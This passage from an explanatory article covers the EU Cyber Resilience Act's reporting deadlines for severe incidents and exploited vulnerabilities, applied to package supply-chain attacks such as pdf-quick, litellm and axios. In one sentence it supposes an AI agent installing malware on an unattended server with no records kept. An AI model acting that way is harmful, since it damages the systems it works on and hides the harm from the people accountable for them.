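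The reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, and they cover products already on the market. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer has to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident or of a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an incident is due within a month, and the final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix is available. The manufacturer sends these reports to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and also has to inform affected users.

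An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code into a product. If pdf-quick stole the publishing token from the developer's laptop, the company might have to report the theft even before the attacker used the token. If the package reached only a test database in a closed environment, the company probably would not have to report it. It could still report a near miss voluntarily, and under the law, reporting does not in itself increase liability.

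For fast attacks, these reports do not replace warnings to registries. PyPI quarantined litellm about two and a half hours after the upload, while the law allows 24 hours for an early warning. The law also requires manufacturers to tell a component's maintainer about any vulnerability they find in it. That makes sense when the vulnerability is an honest mistake, but if an attacker has taken over the maintainer's account, as with axios, the attacker may be the one who reads the message.

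The duty to report also depends on what the company knows. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *CRA reporting obligations* that manufacturers do not have to search their older products for problems. If an agent installs malware on an unattended server and nobody keeps records, the company may never learn that it has something to report.

The 24-hour deadline starts when a company becomes aware, which under the Commission's test means once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU's reporting platform does not yet record the moment of awareness for exploited vulnerabilities, so a company also needs its own records to prove when it became aware. It is unclear when the deadline starts if an AI agent's assessment reaches that degree of certainty at 2 a.m. and the security team reads it at 9 a.m.
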